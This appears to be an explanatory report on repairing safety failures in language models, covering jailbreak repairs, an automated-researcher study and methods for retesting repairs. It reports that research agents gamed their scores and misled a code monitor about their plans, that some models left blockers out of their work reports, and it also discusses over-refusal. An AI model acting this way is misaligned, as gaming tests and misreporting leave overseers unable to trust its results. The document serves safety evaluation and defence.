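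The repaired model resisted all five types of attack better, but in a separate test it also refused substantially more harmless requests. The expert went back to the charts and saw two groups of reversal neurons, one whose own weights point towards harmful content and one whose weights point away from it. Fine-tuning that emphasised the second group caused more over-refusal, perhaps because those neurons already steer the model towards refusing. The revised repair therefore emphasised the first group.

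Zhang and colleagues compared this expert-guided repair with four others.

| Repair | What the training changed | Result on the evaluation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All the model's weights | Few successful attacks, but the score for general ability fell from 0.61 to 0.58 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | General ability preserved, but TAP still succeeded on 16% of prompts and GCG on 14% |
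| RSN-Tune | Neurons chosen by another automatic method | General ability of 0.62, but continued trouble with advanced jailbreaks |
| NeuroBreak, automatic | All the neurons NeuroBreak had picked out, treated equally | Stronger defence overall, but relatively weak against GCG |
| NeuroBreak, expert-guided | The same neurons, with more weight on the expert's choices | Best overall |

The last two rows matter most because both repairs started from the same candidate neurons and differed only in the expert's choices. The expert-guided repair did better than the automatic one on GCG prompts that hid a harmful request behind innocent or humorous wording. It also learned faster, in several cases faster even than full fine-tuning, while changing only 0.2% of the weights.

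This is encouraging evidence for one repair on one small model, but the winning idea came from a single expert, and no comparison group worked without the charts. Someone with the over-refusal result and a plain list of neuron scores might have found the same rule. The samples were also small enough that minor differences between methods could be due to chance. LoRA's 16%, for example, has a 95% interval of about 10% to 24%.

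The case studies used both the analysis prompts and the evaluation prompts, so the expert may have chosen the final repair partly because it did well on the prompts later used to evaluate it. The final comparison measured attack success and general ability but not over-refusal, so the only evidence that the revised repair struck a better balance comes from the expert's earlier trials. All the prompts were in English, and the evaluation used the same five types of attack as the repair.

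### An automated search for repairs

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested repairs for a much wider range of failures. Their "automated researchers", agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to retrain five small open models, with roughly two to seven billion weights each, to reduce ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

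Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It then received a score and tried again. It could also read the other agents' results.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a repair achieves:

closed fraction = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

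If a model gives honest answers 40% of the time before a repair and 70% afterwards, the repair has closed 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or half, of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. For fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.34, while the ordinary average is 0.47. A repair that achieves nothing on one test has a geometric mean of zero, however well it does on the others, which discourages agents from specialising in the easiest test.

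Chen and colleagues added several other controls.

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The agents never saw the questions in the scored tests | Training on the test cases |
| The operating system kept a further, held-out test out of the agents' reach | Repairs that work only on the scored tests |
| Any repair that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following was disqualified | A safer but less useful model |
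| A monitor read the code before each run | Copying a stronger model's answers, or using test data |
| Each agent described its method before seeing the result | Explanations invented afterwards |

The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

After the runs, a second check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the format of a test or misled the monitor about its plans. None of the 39 became a reported repair. A human team under pressure to close a finding could be tempted by the same shortcuts, and rerunning a test until it passes is probably the easiest to overlook.

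### What carried over to other tests

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring repair also improved the model's result on the held-out test. If the repairs had no effect on that test, all ten results would improve by chance about once in 1,000 tries. This is strong evidence that the repairs helped, though doing better than an unrepaired model is an easy standard to meet.

The researchers then chose one repair for each failure, partly based on its held-out result, and tested it in two more ways. In Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The same training methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

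Variety in the tests seems to have been essential, since the improvement didn't carry over when the agents worked towards only one test. Even with several tests, a better score didn't guarantee better behaviour elsewhere. In an extra experiment, the researchers accepted only repairs that a judge considered novel. The novel repairs for power seeking and sycophancy matched or beat the ordinary ones on the scored tests. But in Petri, the novel repair for power seeking did much better, and the one for sycophancy did worse.

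The comparison with human researchers attracted attention but is less informative about repairs. According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The 85% figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it is somewhat exaggerated. If 150 repairs were equally good and each score had a random error of about three percentage points, the best score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

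In another test, on a model close to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Because repairing one failure can worsen another, Sonnet had to work on all ten failures together. With only about 2,400 training examples, the best repaired version scored 65% in Petri, compared with 72% for the released model.

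That is impressive for so little data, but here Sonnet 5 used Petri's scores to improve its repairs, whereas in the main experiments Petri was an independent check on repairs developed with other tests. The 65% therefore shows that the agent could raise this score, and is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through lengthy further training on other tasks, which commercial models often go through.

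*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated repair with similar aims, in which an agent used fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. These failures are all fairly easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when people can't easily check a research task, automated work could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices. The developer would then be confident in a model that was still unsafe.

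### Repairs at frontier developers

OpenAI's recent models show that a developer may have to make the same kind of repair more than once. Notebookcheck, a technology website, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in known jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the share that got through fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, and cites its programme of internal and external jailbreak testing and repair as evidence of Astra's greater robustness. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much any single finding contributed.

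According to Mowshowitz's account of the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had worsened in the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. He thinks this solved only part of the problem. An operator who upgraded to GPT-6.2 Astra because of the earlier 91.5% would have been relying on a different model's result.

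OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the GPT-6.2 models also failed more often to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These omissions can do damage if a user acts on a report that looks complete. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and reports that they substantially reduce the omissions.

OpenAI could notice this problem because it repeats many of its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, both list a test called "Blocker Deception". A developer that invented new tests for every release would find it much harder to tell whether a model had become worse.

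Like Anthropic's changes to the claude.ai system prompt, the Codex instructions protect only people who use that product. An operator who builds a different agent on GPT-6.2 Astra should test for omissions and probably write similar instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that clear instructions can have a large effect. But the institute's comparison measures only that effect, and doesn't show that OpenAI repaired the model's underlying tendency before release.

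Stronger safeguards also disrupt legitimate users' work, and the disruption can differ between products. When Astra's safeguards flag an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can review it before the work continues. A flagged task run through the programming interface stops, so a company that runs automated jobs overnight might find one half-finished in the morning. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI admits the safeguards cause more friction than it wants and plans to adjust them.

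Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff when it temporarily widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity filters for Claude Opus 5.5. It now has to reduce false alarms without blocking fewer dangerous requests, so it needs to measure both false alarms and missed dangerous requests on the same version of the filters before it narrows the margin.

### How a repair can pass its test and fail in use

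A retest should look for the particular ways in which a repair could have failed.

| What can go wrong | Retest that would detect it |
|---|---|
| The model learned the test cases | New prompts from people who have not seen the old ones |
| The harm moved to another category | All hazard categories again, with a maximum acceptable decline in each |
| The model refuses more harmless requests | The same harmless prompts on the old and new versions |
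| Attackers use a different method | An attack type left out of the repair, and attackers who can adapt to the repaired model |

### Training on the test cases

If a developer trains a model on the prompts that revealed a failure, the model may learn to recognise those prompts without improving on similar ones. Suppose a model fails on 30% of the original prompts and 30% of new prompts about the same subject. After a repair, it fails on 2% of the original prompts and 20% of the new ones. The original test shows an improvement of 28 percentage points, but the improvement on new prompts is only 10 points.

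The new prompts should differ from the old ones in more than a few words, so their writers should work from a description of the failure and never see the old prompts. The developer also needs to limit how often it uses the new prompts, because each time a team looks at the result and revises the repair, they become a little more like training material. A sensible arrangement is to use one set to develop the repair, another to choose between versions and a third only once, at the end. Chen and colleagues used a similar arrangement in their main experiments, with the scored tests, the held-out test and Petri.

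A public test can also end up in a model's training data by accident. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version. ExploitBench measures ability rather than safety, but a safety team could refresh its own test prompts in the same way.

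If the new prompts look as artificial as the old ones, the model may also recognise them as tests. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected repairs that made the model more aware of tests. Mowshowitz expects tests in general to become more misleading as models advance, so he sees GPT-6.2's roughly unchanged alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

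### Harm in another category

A repair can reduce one kind of harm and increase another. For example, a model trained to be more helpful to people in distress might also become more willing to agree with their delusions. Retesting only for self-harm would miss this, so the developer should repeat the tests for every hazard category. If people use the model with tools or in long conversations, the developer should repeat the tests under those conditions too.

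The more categories a developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look worse by chance. With 12 categories and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Before changing the repair, the developer should use new prompts to retest any category that appears to have declined.

The opposite mistake is to treat an unclear result as proof that nothing got worse. Chen and colleagues disqualified a repair if the repaired model's 95% interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the original model's interval. This rule catches large declines but can easily miss moderate ones if the test is small. On a hypothetical test with 200 questions, a model could fall from 60% to 47% after a repair and still pass, because the two intervals would overlap.

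It is safer to decide in advance how large a decline is acceptable. If the limit is two percentage points, the repair should pass only when the interval for the change excludes a larger decline. This test usually requires many more prompts, so a developer may have to reserve it for the most serious categories.

### Over-refusal

Safety training is likely to increase refusals as a side effect, because the training examples often pair dangerous requests with refusals. The model can learn that the subject itself is forbidden. The NeuroBreak expert discovered this side effect only by adding a test that wasn't part of the original diagnosis.

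The best prompts for this retest are harmless requests that closely resemble the repaired failure. After a repair for questions about poisons, the testers might ask which garden plants are dangerous to cats. The test with verified customers in the support assistant example had the same purpose. Ordinary requests, such as writing a poem, would rarely reveal the problem.

Testers should run the same prompts on the old and new versions and compare the responses in pairs. Suppose the old version refuses 10 of 500 harmless prompts and the new one refuses 20. The confidence intervals for the two refusal rates overlap, but the new version might have refused 12 prompts that the old one answered, and answered only two that the old one refused. If the repair had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

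Whether a repair is worthwhile also depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones each month. A repair cuts unsafe responses to harmful requests from 5% to 1%, but raises refusals of harmless ones from 0.5% to 2%. Each month, it prevents 40 unsafe responses and causes 15,000 extra refusals, or 375 for each unsafe response prevented. That could be a good trade if the unsafe responses would help someone build a weapon, but a poor one if they are mildly rude jokes.

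### New attacks

A model can resist every attack used in its repair and still be vulnerable to others. The NeuroBreak evaluation used new prompts but familiar attack types, so it can't show how the repaired model would respond to a new type. A simple extension would be to repair the model using four of the five attack types, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each type has been left out once. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model took less than a minute in the team's speed tests, so the experts' work would take up most of the time.

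Attack types that work in similar ways should be left out of a repair together when testing whether it stops unfamiliar attacks. The second NeuroBreak expert found that AutoDAN, GPT-Fuzzer and the human-written jailbreaks all add a template to the original request and seem to exploit the same weakness, while TAP rewrites the request and takes a different route through the model. If a repair that used AutoDAN and GPT-Fuzzer also stopped the human-written jailbreaks, that would be weak evidence that it could stop TAP.

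The hardest retest gives attackers access to the repaired model and time to adapt. Testers have to train or hire attackers to work on the new version, and give them at least as many attempts as attackers had against the old one. If the new attackers succeed as often as the old ones did before the repair, the developer has stopped a particular method without making the model much harder to attack. Gray Swan's test of Claude Haiku 5.5 was not a retest of this kind, because it used an attacker trained on older models.

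People will keep inventing attacks after the retest, so the developer or operator should add new ones to the test set and rerun it after each change to the model, instructions or filters. The old attacks should also stay in the set, because GPT-6.2's decline in jailbreak resistance shows that a later model can lose protection an earlier one had.
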